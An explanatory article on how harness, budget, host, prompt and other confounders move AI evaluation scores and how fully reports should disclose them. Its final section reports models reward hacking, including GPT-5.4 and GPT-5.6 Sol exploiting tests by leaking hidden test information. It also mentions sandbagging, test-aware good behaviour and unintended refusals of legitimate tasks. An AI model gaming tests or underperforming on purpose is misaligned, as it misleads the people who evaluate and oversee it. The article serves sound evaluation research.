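# How completely AI evaluation reports must disclose confounders

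## Evaluation reports and how a confounder enters a score

An evaluation report is any document that publishes the result of testing an artificial intelligence (AI) system, along with whatever the testers wrote down about how they ran the test. It may be one row on a public leaderboard or a document of several hundred pages. Developers issue these reports when they release a model, and academic groups, government institutes and private testing firms issue them too. Buyers, regulators and other researchers rely on them. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sought comments on its draft *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* in January 2026, it mentioned procurement and implementation among the decisions affected.

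Most reports lead with a score, such as the percentage of programming tasks that a system completed. The score depends on the model, but also on the software around it, the time and money the testers allowed, the scoring rule and many other factors. Readers tend to credit the score to the model, though any of these other factors, called confounders, may explain a high or low result just as well. How fully evaluators should disclose confounders, and in what form, remains unsettled.

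### What goes into a score

Early tests of language models put a question to the model and marked the answer. Many current tests set a task that takes dozens of steps, such as repairing a fault in a software project, and let the model use tools along the way. The software that runs this exchange is the harness, which some researchers call a scaffold. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, a study of AI agents on medical tasks, write the exchange as a loop. At step t the task is in some state sₜ, which includes the history so far, the files and the remaining budget. The harness h builds a context cₜ from that state, and this context is all that the model m receives. The model responds with an action aₜ, perhaps a request to open a file. The harness carries out the action, collects the result oₜ and updates the state:

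cₜ = Cₕ(sₜ),  aₜ ~ πₘ(· | cₜ),  (oₜ, sₜ₊₁) ~ Uₕ(· | sₜ, aₜ; x)

Here x is the task and πₘ is the model's distribution over possible responses. The model appears in only one of the three expressions. The loop runs until the harness's stopping rule ends it, and a scoring rule then turns the whole sequence of steps into a number between 0 and 1.

Plain question-and-answer tests have the same dependence in a milder form. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes two cases. A limit on response length can cut a model off before it reaches its answer, so it appears unable to solve a problem it was about to solve. Two answer extractors, the small programs that pick the final answer out of the model's text, can also give different scores to identical text. The company that hosts the model can affect the score as well. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science,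 in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), warns that different hosts may serve the same model with materially different capabilities, for instance because one stores the model's parameters at lower precision.

A score therefore depends on the model, its settings, the harness, the budget, the task environment, the test items and the scorer. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) complain in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that researchers rarely disclose the harness and almost never hold it constant across comparisons.

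### The strict sense and the looser one

The word "confounder" comes from statistics and epidemiology, where researchers often cannot decide who receives a treatment. For example, coffee drinkers may have more lung cancer than other people because more of them smoke. Smoking confounds the comparison because it is associated with coffee drinking and also causes lung cancer. In AI testing, the treatment is the choice of model and the outcome is the score, so a confounder in the strict sense is a factor that is associated with which model was tested and also affects the score.

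Some variables satisfy this traditional definition and yet introduce bias when a researcher controls for them, as VanderWeele and Shpitser (2013) point out in *On the definition of a confounder*. They define confounding first, then define a confounder in terms of it. Let A be the treatment and Yₐ the outcome that would have followed had the treatment been a. There is no confounding given a set of background variables S if Yₐ is independent of A once S is fixed. A confounder is then a pre-treatment variable that belongs to at least one set that removes the confounding when controlled for and has no smaller subset that does so. On this definition, a variable is a confounder only relative to a stated treatment and outcome. The paper adds that researchers usually cannot test for confounding without further experiments or strong assumptions.

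A confounder must come before the treatment. If a developer tunes a harness to its own model, the harness results from the choice of model. That makes it a mediator, which *Tutorials in population neuroimaging* explains is a variable on the path from cause to outcome. The term "confounder" fits better when something earlier determines both the model and the harness. The obvious candidate is the company that ran the test, since a company will usually test its own model in its own harness.

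Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, study a case where the strict sense of "confounder" applies as it stands. They consider records of ordinary use, in which people choose a model and then rate its output. A reader who likes concise prose may pick a model known for concision and also rate it more favourably. A programmer's familiarity with a project may affect both which coding assistant she uses and whether its fix works. A model's average rating in such records therefore differs from the quantity of interest, the average outcome if the whole population had used that model. Assigning models at random breaks the link between the user and the choice. Benchmark evaluators can avoid the problem more easily because they decide which model runs and can give every model the same tasks under the same conditions, but confounding returns when someone compares results from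 different set-ups.

In AI evaluation, people mostly use "confounder" more loosely, to mean any factor other than the property being claimed that affects the score and so could explain the result instead. This includes mediators. It also applies to a single score with no comparison. If the test answers were in a model's training data, for example, memorization could explain its high score even though nobody has tested a second model. The looser sense is more useful for disclosure because readers want to know every way the stated conclusion could be wrong.

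A possible confounder may turn out to be weak. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a benchmark that counts how often AI agents take illegitimate shortcuts, tests each agent in its native harness, so model and harness are "confounded by construction". As a check, it also reran two models in a shared harness. The shortcut rate rose from 50.9% to 58.0% for GPT-5.4 and fell from 71.1% to 67.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Neither shift was distinguishable from zero after averaging across task settings, and *BAITBENCH* concludes that the harness had no significant effect. However, the raw gap between the models shrank from about 20 points to 9. The check makes it unlikely that the harness alone explains the gap, but the size of the difference between the models remains rather uncertain.

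### Two models and two harnesses

This example uses invented numbers to show the arithmetic of confounding. Models A and B each take the same test in a basic harness and in a strong one.

| | Basic harness | Strong harness |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | 58 |
| Model B | 52 | 60 |

Suppose the developer of A publishes A's score in the strong harness beside B's score in the basic one. A appears to lead by 58 to 52. In either shared harness A trails by 2. Adding and subtracting B's score in the strong harness splits the published gap into its parts:

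58 − 52 = (58 − 60) + (60 − 52) = −2 + 8 = 6

The −2 is the difference between the models, and the 8 is the difference between the harnesses. Both published scores are accurate, but the worse model has the higher score.

A note that the harnesses differed would warn readers, but it would not let them work out from the scores of 58 and 52 whether A is really ahead by 4 points or behind by 2. To find out, someone would have to run A in the basic harness or B in the strong one.

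### Interaction, noise and the wrong test

The sum above works because the strong harness adds 8 points to both models. Suppose it added 12 to A, for a score of 62. B would then lead by 2 in the basic harness and A would lead by 2 in the strong one, so no single number would describe the difference between the models. Statisticians call this an interaction and epidemiologists call it effect modification. The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* gives the example of an exposure that triples the rate of a disease in men and multiplies it by 1.5 in women. Both figures are correct, and the interaction is a finding in its own right. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, recommends reporting an interaction at every level of the modifying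 factor instead of only adjusting for it.

Such interactions occur in AI tests. In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.4 led GLM-5.1 by 2.5 points in a minimal harness and trailed it by 2 in the fullest one. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), a controlled comparison on a benchmark for general AI assistants, also found that harness effects varied by model and even reversed with task difficulty. When harness effects vary by model, testing two models in different harnesses is close to meaningless as a comparison of the models, and a comparison in one shared harness holds only for that harness.

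Random noise is a separate problem from confounding. The same model in the same harness may score 50 on one run and 53 on the next, because models sample their responses and small differences accumulate over a long task. More runs and more test items reduce this noise, and good statistical tools can estimate what remains. NIST demonstrated one family of these tools on data from 22 models. Repetition does not remove a confounder, so rerunning the misleading comparison above a thousand times would only measure the 6-point lead more precisely.

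Wang and colleagues measured these parts by running five models in five harnesses, three times each, on 107 medical tasks. On average across four kinds of task, the model accounted for 58% of the variation in scores, the harness for 12%, the interaction between the two for 12%, and differences between repeated runs for 18%. These shares apply to the models and harnesses tested, and the model's share would be smaller if the models were more closely matched. The harness is not a confounder in this experiment because every model ran in every harness. It would become one if a reader compared two models' scores from different harnesses.

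Finally, a test can measure the wrong thing, which psychologists call a failure of construct validity. Lin (2025), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, distinguishes this from statistical error and from confounding, which threatens what he calls internal validity. Even if a language model agrees with the statement "I worry about the future" every time it is asked, under perfectly controlled conditions, its answer is poor evidence of anxiety, because nobody has established that the model has the features that anxiety requires in people.

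*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a common commercial configuration for agents in which the harness makes every critical decision and the model only fills in templates. Models tie under this configuration. Running them all in the same harness keeps the comparison from being confounded, but it does not ensure that the test measures the right thing, and here the score carries little information about the models.

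### The claim decides what counts as a confounder

In the example, A's score of 58 against B's 52 misleads a reader who wants to compare models. But if each developer sells its model only with the harness it was tested with, the 6-point lead is real for a customer choosing between the two products. The harness is then part of what the customer is buying and no longer a confounder.

An evaluator cannot list a score's confounders before settling what the score is supposed to show. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) sorts the claims evaluators usually make into three kinds and matches each kind with a harness.

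One claim an evaluation report can make is about capability under strong elicitation, meaning that a system can complete tasks of a certain type when testers do their best to draw out its abilities. The right harness for this claim is the strongest credible one, with the tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably have. A weak harness or a small budget is a confounder because it may have caused the system's failures. If the score is still climbing when the budget runs out, OpenAI wants evaluators to present it as a lower bound.

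A controlled comparison is the claim that system A outperforms system B in a shared set-up. Tasks, scoring and budget stay fixed, and the harness is either the same for both systems or comes from a standard set that the testers chose beforehand. Vats and Golev (2026) state in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* that a comparison of models is valid when the harness is fixed, and mixes the effects of model and harness when the harness varies. A modest budget does not weaken a claim about the shared set-up if it is the same for both systems, but it would undermine a claim about the most that either could do.

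The remaining kind of claim is about safeguard robustness, meaning that a system's protections hold against a determined attack. Here the harness may belong to the attacker. Testers who try only simple prompts can find that the safeguards hold when a better-equipped attacker would break them, so their result supports only a claim about simple prompts. OpenAI leaves aside claims about misalignment and about a model's propensities (what it tends to do, rather than what it can do), saying that researchers do not yet understand how the choice of harness affects such tests.

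The role of a developer's own harness depends on the claim being made. It confounds a comparison of models, is part of what is being compared in a comparison of products, and may be what testers should use in a test of maximum capability. OpenAI asks evaluators who compare systems in differently optimised set-ups to label the result as "system-to-system" or as a strong-elicitation comparison. Zhang and colleagues argue that people still read benchmark scores as rankings of models, and that this use requires isolating the model's contribution. They accept the objection that separating model from harness is artificial as a description of deployment, where agents always consist of both.

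The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says that how far to standardise prompts and settings depends on the goal of the test, but that the scoring of outputs should be comparable in every case. If two graders apply different standards, their scores cannot be used to compare models or products.

### Where evaluators record the conditions

Evaluators publish or store this information in several kinds of document. A model card is a short, structured document that describes a model, its intended uses and its test results. A system card is a longer report that developers of the most advanced models publish with a release, and it covers capabilities, safety tests and safeguards. A harness specification precisely describes the harness that produced a score, preferably in machine-readable form. A run record logs an evaluation run's configuration, inputs, outputs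 and scores. Both kinds of card are mostly prose for human readers, while software can search and compare harness specifications and run records if they share a format.

Three questions remain. How complete must the disclosure be before a reader can rely on a report's particular claim? Does a long list of known confounders help that reader, or does it make the result seem more credible than the listed facts justify? How do the two reporting norms, the prose card and the machine-readable record, compare in practice?

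## How much harness, budget and serving choices move scores

A short report cannot list every setting, so its author needs to know which settings can move a score enough to change the conclusion. Researchers have measured the effects of the harness, the budget, the sampling temperature and the company that hosts the model. Many of these measurements come from public leaderboards, where different teams ran the same model in different harnesses for their own reasons. A few research groups have run every model in their study in every harness on the same tasks, and their results are easier to trust.

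### Harness gaps on public leaderboards

SWE-bench Pro tests whether an agent can fix faults in real software. Its public set has 731 tasks in four programming languages. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in SEAL, a standard harness, and 55.4% in Claude Code, the coding tool of its developer Anthropic. Zhang and colleagues, who quote both figures, point out that the six leading models were only 4.9 percentage points apart in SEAL. Changing the harness therefore moved Opus 4.5's score by about twice that spread. The figures come from a leaderboard published by Morph, a software vendor, and do not show which feature of Claude Code made the difference. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), compares models by running them all in the same plain command-line harness.

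The gaps are similar on SWE-bench Verified, an older set of 500 Python tasks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own tests, reports in *Why benchmarking is hard* that switching the harness changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) includes results in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 264 of the 500 tasks in a minimal harness and 316 in one with more tools.

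The largest gaps come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a project to run many models on many benchmarks with shared software. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025) describes 21,730 runs of 9 models on 9 benchmarks, which cost about $40,000. Zhang and colleagues report that on one of those benchmarks, a 50-task subset of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-Agent, a harness built for coding, and 34% in HAL's own general-purpose harness. With the same change of harness, GPT-5 fell from 46% to 12%, and o4-mini lost nearly 48 points.

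HAL's gaps call for caution. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) notes that the leaderboard does not run every model with every harness or repeat each pair equally often, so its averages depend on which pairs were run. A more serious problem affected a customer-service test in which agents change airline bookings. Across nine models and 41 tasks, HAL's general-purpose harness trailed a purpose-built one by 13 points. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, traced the gap to the grader, which ran only when a conversation formally ended. The general-purpose harness often closed conversations in a way that did not trigger the grader, so the grader scored only 51% of that harness's runs, against 98% for the purpose-built one. HAL stored the ungraded runs as failures. When Liu graded the missing runs by the benchmark's own rule, the general-purpose harness rose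 from 30% to 43% and the pooled gap closed.

HAL's maintainers confirmed the error and now mark the affected rows as a lower bound. Liu's correction covers the airline test but not the coding tasks. The score swings on those tasks involve the same general-purpose harness, so they would be better evidence after a similar check.

### Controlled comparisons

*Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) ran three models in seven harnesses on 350 software-repair tasks, three times each, for a total of 22,050 runs. The task prompt, starting code, one-hour time limit and scoring were the same in every run. Each harness kept its own tools, memory and stopping rules because the experiment compared these. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, with gaps calculated from the published averages.

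| Harness | GLM 5.1 | Qwen 3.6-flash | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Gap between models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes Agent | 73.1 | 62.8 | 81.7 | 18.9 |
| OpenClaw | 71.2 | 60.9 | 79.8 | 18.9 |
| ZeroClaw | 69.7 | 58.3 | 76.1 | 17.8 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 69.1 | 56.8 | 76.5 | 19.7 |
| nanobot | 68.7 | 52.5 | 79.6 | 27.1 |
| Meta-Harness | 65.7 | 45.1 | 74.9 | 29.8 |
| GenericAgent | 62.9 | 38.5 | 71.5 | 33.0 |
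| Gap between harnesses | 10.2 | 24.3 | 10.2 | |

In this experiment the model mattered more than the harness, but a harness gap of 10 to 24 points is large enough to reverse many published rankings. Meta-Harness, a method that automatically rewrites a harness, started here from GenericAgent and received feedback on the same 350 tasks used to score it. Zheng and colleagues warn against treating its gains as a fair win.

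*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan et al., 2026) tested seven harnesses with ten models on 274 office and software tasks, scoring the finished files. For nine of the models, scores in the best and worst harnesses differed by 5.0 to 9.5 points. The tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller model that the researchers hosted themselves, scored 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose. On a separate set of 26 tasks with images or other non-text material, Kimi-K3 had an even wider gap, scoring 72.7 in OpenClaw and 28.1 in Codex, OpenAI's coding harness.

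On the larger set of tasks, most of the gaps between harnesses were modest, but so were most of the differences between models. Eight of the ten models had averages within 5 points of one another, so for each of those eight, changing the harness could move the score about as far as changing the model, or further. The experiment has two weaknesses: the researchers ran each combination of model and harness only once, and the gaps would be smaller without one harness, Nanobot, which came last for six of the ten models.

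Evidence that a model is insensitive to the harness on one set of tasks is a poor reason to leave the harness out of a report on another. In *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a test of long office tasks in several languages, GLM-5.1's score varied by less than 1 point across four harnesses. But its score varied by 10.2 points in the table above, and by 13 points when Zhang and colleagues ran it on 100 coding tasks in three harnesses ranging from minimal to elaborate. Strong models can also be sensitive to the harness. Yao and colleagues found that models with higher average scores varied less, but Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded on 92.3% of *PolyWorkBench* tasks in Claude Code and 69.8% in Codex, two of the same four harnesses.

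### Splitting the variation into parts

A list of gaps does not show how much of the variation in scores comes from the harness overall. *MedicalHarness*, the study of medical agents by Wang and colleagues, answers this by splitting each score into parts. Let ȳₘₕₛ be the average score of model m in harness h on repeated run s. Then

ȳₘₕₛ = μ + αₘ + βₕ + γₘₕ + εₘₕₛ

Here μ is the average of all the scores. The model effect αₘ is the model's average minus μ, and the harness effect βₕ is the harness's average minus μ. The interaction γₘₕ is what remains of a model-harness pair's average after subtracting μ, αₘ and βₕ. It is positive when a model does better in a harness than the two separate effects would predict. Finally, εₘₕₛ is one run's score minus its pair's average.

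Because every model runs in every harness the same number of times, the squared parts add up exactly:

SS(total) = SS(model) + SS(harness) + SS(interaction) + SS(runs)

Each SS is a sum of squares over all the scores, and dividing it by the total gives that part's share of the variation. The model accounted for more than half of the variation on average across four kinds of medical task, but the shares differed widely between them. When agents had to find facts in long patient histories, the harness accounted for 25% alone and 40% together with the interaction. In multi-step work on clinical data, where agents rarely succeeded, differences between repeated runs accounted for 40%, slightly more than the model's 36%.

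The same formula works on the average scores published for the two grids of coding tasks, and the shares come out very differently.

| Study | Models × harnesses | Model | Harness | Interaction | Repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 5 × 5 | 58% | 12% | 12% | 18% |
| Zheng and colleagues | 3 × 7 | 77% | 18% | 5% | mixed into the other parts |
| Zhang and colleagues | 3 × 3 | 3% | 88% | 9% | mixed into the other parts |

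Most of the contrast comes from what each group chose to test. Zhang and colleagues picked three models that were almost level on a leaderboard, and three harnesses that they had designed to differ. Zheng and colleagues used three models that were about 24 points apart on average. So there is no general answer to whether the model or the harness matters more. Zhang and colleagues claim that the harness often dominates, but they limit this claim to long tasks and models of similar strength. Those are also the conditions in which people look most closely at leaderboards.

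### Why one correction cannot fix the scores

If harness effects were the same for every model, nobody would need to rerun anything. Somebody could measure each harness once and publish a table of adjustments, and readers could convert any score to a common harness. The interaction prevents this. Moving model m from harness h to harness k changes its expected score by

(βₖ − βₕ) + (γₘₖ − γₘₕ)

The first bracket is the same for every model, so earlier tests on other models can supply it. The second is specific to this model, so measuring it requires running the model in both harnesses.

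In Zheng and colleagues' study, moving from GenericAgent to Hermes Agent raised scores by 14.9 points on average, but Qwen 3.6-flash gained 24.3. Adding the average gain to each model's GenericAgent score would therefore put Qwen 9.4 points too low and each of the other two models 4.7 points too high. This study had the smallest interaction share, at 5%. An average correction would be even less useful in *MedicalHarness*, where the interaction was as large as the harness effect.

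Even a single harness feature can affect models differently. Wang and colleagues built a simple harness whose features they could switch off one at a time. When they removed its planning tool, which keeps a list of remaining steps in view, GPT-OSS-120B's success on browser tasks fell by 18 points, while Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's did not change. The best complete harness also differed from model to model, but it was clearly ahead of the runner-up in only 2 of the 20 combinations of model and task type.

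### How much of the task the harness does

Some of the largest harness effects have little to do with how well the model reasons. In *MedicalHarness*, on the two kinds of task that required an answer, the share of runs that ended with one differed between harnesses by up to 54 points. On questions that the model answered in every harness, scores usually differed by only 2 to 6 points. A run scores zero if the harness runs out of time or loses the answer file, just as it does if the model's answer is wrong.

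In an extreme case, Zheng and colleagues connected the OpenClaw harness to their benchmark in a bare version that required the model to write out its code changes as text in a strict format. The model solved 19.3% of the tasks, and 69.1% of its submissions had formatting errors that stopped the scoring software from applying them. When they let the model edit the files directly and had the benchmark's software extract the changes, the same model in the same harness solved 71.2%.

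The harness can also do so much of the work that different models get the same score, as in the configuration described earlier. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* describes a test in which an agent downloads pages of trade records from an unreliable server, removes duplicates and submits a clean set. The harness handled the retries, paging, duplicates and submission. Agents based on Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5, and a script with no language model scored 96.8.

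The researchers then gave all of those decisions to the model and replaced the scorer, which had graded the form of a submission, with one that compared the records with the true ones. Eight models that had been indistinguishable now ranged from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to 0 for Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-7B, on a scale from 0 to 1. Neither change alone was enough to separate them. The weakest models may have failed partly through clerical errors, since they now had to write out the whole record set themselves. Even so, readers could have known the original harness's name and exact version without knowing that it performed nearly all of the task. They would also have needed to know which decisions it left to the model.

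Harness choice matters for claims about what a model can do at its best. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a case study of a benchmark on reproducing published research, compared several harnesses with the same models. It reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 each solve every task if the best harness for each task is picked afterwards. The 100% is generous because trying several harnesses gives a model several chances, but it does mean that a failure in any one harness was weak evidence that the model could not do the task. Harness choice also changes measured safety behaviour, since OpenAI reports that safeguards that hold up in a basic harness may fail in a stronger one.

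### Budget

An agent with a larger budget can try more approaches and recover from more mistakes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested this on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks for security exercises. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at 100 million. OpenAI cites this result without the underlying scores, so the 59% can't be compared directly with the percentage-point gaps above. Still, a report that gave the score at 10 million tokens without stating the limit would have led readers to badly underestimate the system.

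A larger budget does not always raise scores. Kapoor and Stroebl found that higher reasoning effort, a setting that makes a model think longer before responding, lowered accuracy in most of their runs. Time limits can also lower scores in a slow harness. In *WildClawBench* (2026), a test of long practical tasks, runs in Claude Code more often ran out of time before producing anything to grade. The model MiMo V2 Pro scored 18 points lower in Claude Code than in Hermes Agent. A longer limit might have narrowed that gap, so the apparent difference between harnesses is partly a budget effect.

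For the same reason, a statement that two systems had "the same budget" is incomplete without a unit. All seven harnesses in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues had a one-hour limit per task, but with GLM 5.1 the cost of the 350 tasks ranged from $86 in GenericAgent to $525 in nanobot. Higher spending did not reliably lead to higher scores, since GenericAgent scored lowest but nanobot ranked only fifth.

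Models are also limited in how much text they can take in at once, and many harnesses deal with this by compaction, which means replacing older parts of the history with a summary. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 does better on its cyber ranges when the harness uses compaction, but gives no figure in its text. Wang and colleagues tested a similar feature in their adjustable harness, with a limit of 65,536 input tokens per request. Switching off summaries cut Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's success on browser tasks from 44% to about 5%, and the history overflowed the limit in 67 of 72 runs. In the commercial-style harnesses, which used the models' full input length, summarization happened in only 2% to 5% of runs, so it could have had little effect. Compaction is therefore worth reporting along with the input limit, because readers can tell little from either one alone about whether compaction affected the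 score.

### Temperature, prompts and the company that hosts the model

Temperature controls how much randomness a model uses when it picks each word. At zero, the model nearly always picks the most likely word. Epoch AI found default temperatures of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1 in four popular software libraries that run GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. The wording of the instructions also differed between libraries.

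Epoch AI ran OpenAI's open model gpt-oss with various prompts and temperatures. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but Epoch AI says the differences were not statistically significant and that scores vary this much even when it repeats a test unchanged. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* attributed the range to the configuration and left out this caveat. The experiment suggests that for a recent model on a simple test, prompt wording and temperature matter much less than the harness does for an agent, though 198 questions are too few to detect a small effect from either setting.

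The company that hosts the model can affect scores far more. Evaluators often access open models through a third party's interface. Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA Diamond through different hosts, averaging four runs for each and keeping everything else constant. GLM-4.6 scored around 80% with the best hosts and below 40% with the worst, according to The Decoder's reading of Epoch AI's charts, which cover 15 hosts.

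Much of that gap came from failures in service. Some hosts refused requests when traffic was heavy, and others returned empty or shortened responses or allowed fewer tokens than they advertised. One never received the instruction that sets reasoning effort, so the model performed equally well at all three levels. Epoch AI retried each failed question up to three times and then counted it as wrong, which made unreliable hosts look as bad as possible. In its regular testing, it clears such errors before publishing a score. A careful evaluator would probably see a smaller gap, but readers can't tell how careful the evaluator was unless the report gives the host and the number of failed calls. The problem was worse for the newer GLM-4.6 than for established models, and people most want results for new models.

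The choice of interface can change a model's score even when the developer hosts the model itself. OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from using its newer interface instead of the standard one. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reports a difference of 23 points between its own interface and the standard one on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents. Both figures are self-reported, and both developers have an interest in steering customers to their preferred interface.

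### The settings in order of measured effect

Epoch AI says at one point that the harness has the biggest impact on performance and at another that the host does. Both statements can be defended, because the order depends on the kind of test and on whether one looks at typical or extreme cases. For agents on long tasks, the evidence supports this order:

| Setting | Measured effect | When it matters most |
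|---|---|---|
| Harness | Usually 5 to 15 points; more than 40 in the widest controlled gap | Long tasks, and models of similar strength |
| Budget | Up to 59% improvement, still rising at the highest limit | Long tasks where an agent can check its own success |
| Host and interface | About 40 points between best and worst host; 3% to 23 points between interfaces | Open models, especially new ones |
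| Prompt wording and temperature | 6 points, within the noise | Small question-and-answer tests |

The harness ranks first because several independent groups have found that it has large effects on scores, using different tasks and models. There are fewer measurements of budget's effect, so its rank is less certain. The host should probably rank first when a third party serves an open model, and a plain question-and-answer test may have hardly any harness to report.

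Even a one-page report on an agent should therefore name the harness and its version, and state which decisions the harness makes instead of the model. It should give the limits on tokens, turns and time, and state whether the score was still rising when the agent reached them. It should also include one line for the host and interface and another for the number of runs that ended without a gradable answer. Reporting that number would have exposed both the airline error on HAL and the formatting failures in OpenClaw. Temperature and the exact prompt can go in an attached file.

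## Confounders that a list of settings does not reveal

An evaluator could publish the harness, the budget, the host and the exact prompt and still report a misleading score. Suppose an agent found the answer file on the test machine and copied it. The settings would match those of a legitimate run, and only someone who read the transcript, the step-by-step record of the agent's actions, would notice. Other problems can be found only by examining the test items or probing what a model remembers from its training data.

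OpenAI names five hazards of this kind in its playbook for outside evaluators.

| Hazard | What happens | Usual effect on a capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | The system gets credit through a shortcut in the task or scorer | Too high |
| Refusals | The model declines a task that it could have done | Too low |
| Contamination | The model saw the tasks or answers in training, or finds them during the test | Too high |
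| Broken items | The task is impossible, or the scorer rejects correct work | Too low |
| Sandbagging | The model underperforms on purpose | Too low |

Some of these errors raise a score and others lower it, so they can partly cancel, and a plausible total is not evidence that they are absent. The directions in the table are for capability tests. In a safeguard test, a refusal is usually the behaviour testers want, and a model that behaves well because it recognises the test will look safer than it is.

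### Reward hacking

METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, reports its results as a time horizon. This is the length of task, in working time for a human expert, at which METR predicts that an agent will succeed half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR runs each agent six times on each of more than a hundred software tasks and fits a logistic curve to the results. If t is the human time for a task, the curve has the form

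p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p(t) is the predicted chance of success on a task of length t, β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the chance is one half.

GPT-5.4's successes initially implied a horizon of roughly 13 hours. According to OpenAI, human reviewers then found that some of those successes came from reward hacking, and correcting for this lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. The estimate likely changed so much partly because METR's suite has few tasks of that length. METR (2026) counted only 31 that would take a human 8 hours or more, up from 14 before an expansion, so reclassifying a few successes can shift the curve substantially.

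METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag runs that may contain reward hacks, and its staff flag others by hand. Several people then review the flagged runs and correct the scores. Unflagged runs keep their scores, so a reward hack that nobody thought to search for may go uncorrected.

Reviewers also need to know how the evaluator defines cheating. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task disallows. In one case from its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model put code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests (METR, 2026). In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR believes that the harness's prompts and task wording can change how often models cheat, so a cheating rate from one set-up may not apply to another.

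Evaluators must then decide how to score the runs with confirmed hacks. METR's standard rule counts them as failures, although the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if no shortcut had existed. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270, depending only on this rule. A report should therefore state how many runs the reviewers read, how they chose them, how many hacks they confirmed, how they rescored the hacked runs, and the results before and after rescoring. OpenAI's account of the GPT-5.4 case gives both estimates but not the number of runs that METR disqualified.

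### Refusals

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and a model may also refuse a legitimate test question that resembles one. A scorer that looks only for the right answer then records the refusal as inability.

The size of this effect can change between versions of a model. According to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system card, GPT-5.4 avoided refusing harmless requests about advanced biology 69.6% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so 98.9% of the time. If a biology test contained similar requests, GPT-5.6 Sol could score far higher than GPT-5.4 even if it were no more capable in biology.

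Evaluators can find explicit refusals by searching transcripts for stock phrases. A model may also refuse by giving a vague or incomplete answer, which a keyword search will miss. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends reading transcripts as well, but concedes that no robust method exists for avoiding unintended refusals.

A more direct check is to run the same tasks on a version of the model that refuses less. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI gave AISI such a version for cyber tasks, along with a version close to the one it launched. The difference in score between two such versions estimates how much refusals lower the score, although the changes that reduce refusals may affect the model in other ways. For a closed model, only the developer can supply the version that refuses less.

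OpenAI wants reports to state whether refusals affected the results and, if so, how many samples they compromised. Dropping those samples and publishing the score on the rest makes the score too high if the model mostly refuses hard questions. It is safe only if the model refuses easy and hard questions equally often.

### Contamination

Developers train their models on large amounts of public text and code, which may include public benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified is especially exposed because its tasks come from open-source projects, where anyone can read the original fixes. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company noticed the problem in its own models. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a new parameter called "edit_only" that the task description did not explicitly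 ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 mentioned that the software's maintainers had perhaps added this parameter around version 4.1, which was correct.

OpenAI then built an automated probe. For each task, GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview over 15 turns, adapting its approach as it went. A judge model rated how much task-specific detail each response contained. For some tasks, every model reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from the original code word for word.

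A positive result from this probe is strong evidence, because a model is very unlikely to guess such a comment. The main risk is that GPT-5, which was given the answers, revealed some of them in its questions. OpenAI had another judge check the strongest cases for leaks and then read the examples it published.

A negative result from the contamination probe is much weaker evidence than a positive one, because a model could benefit from a solution that no questioner can get it to repeat. OpenAI compares contamination to showing students the exam in advance, which helps them even if they cannot recite the answers. The probe also left out reasoning models, and it does not measure how many points contamination added to a score. OpenAI reports evidence that models are more likely to solve problems they saw in training, but gives no figure for the effect.

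OpenAI's probe for memorized answers found fewer and milder cases on SWE-bench Pro than on the earlier benchmark, and no model reproduced a complete fix. OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro. But the probe tests only a model's memory, so it cannot detect answers that an agent looks up during the test.

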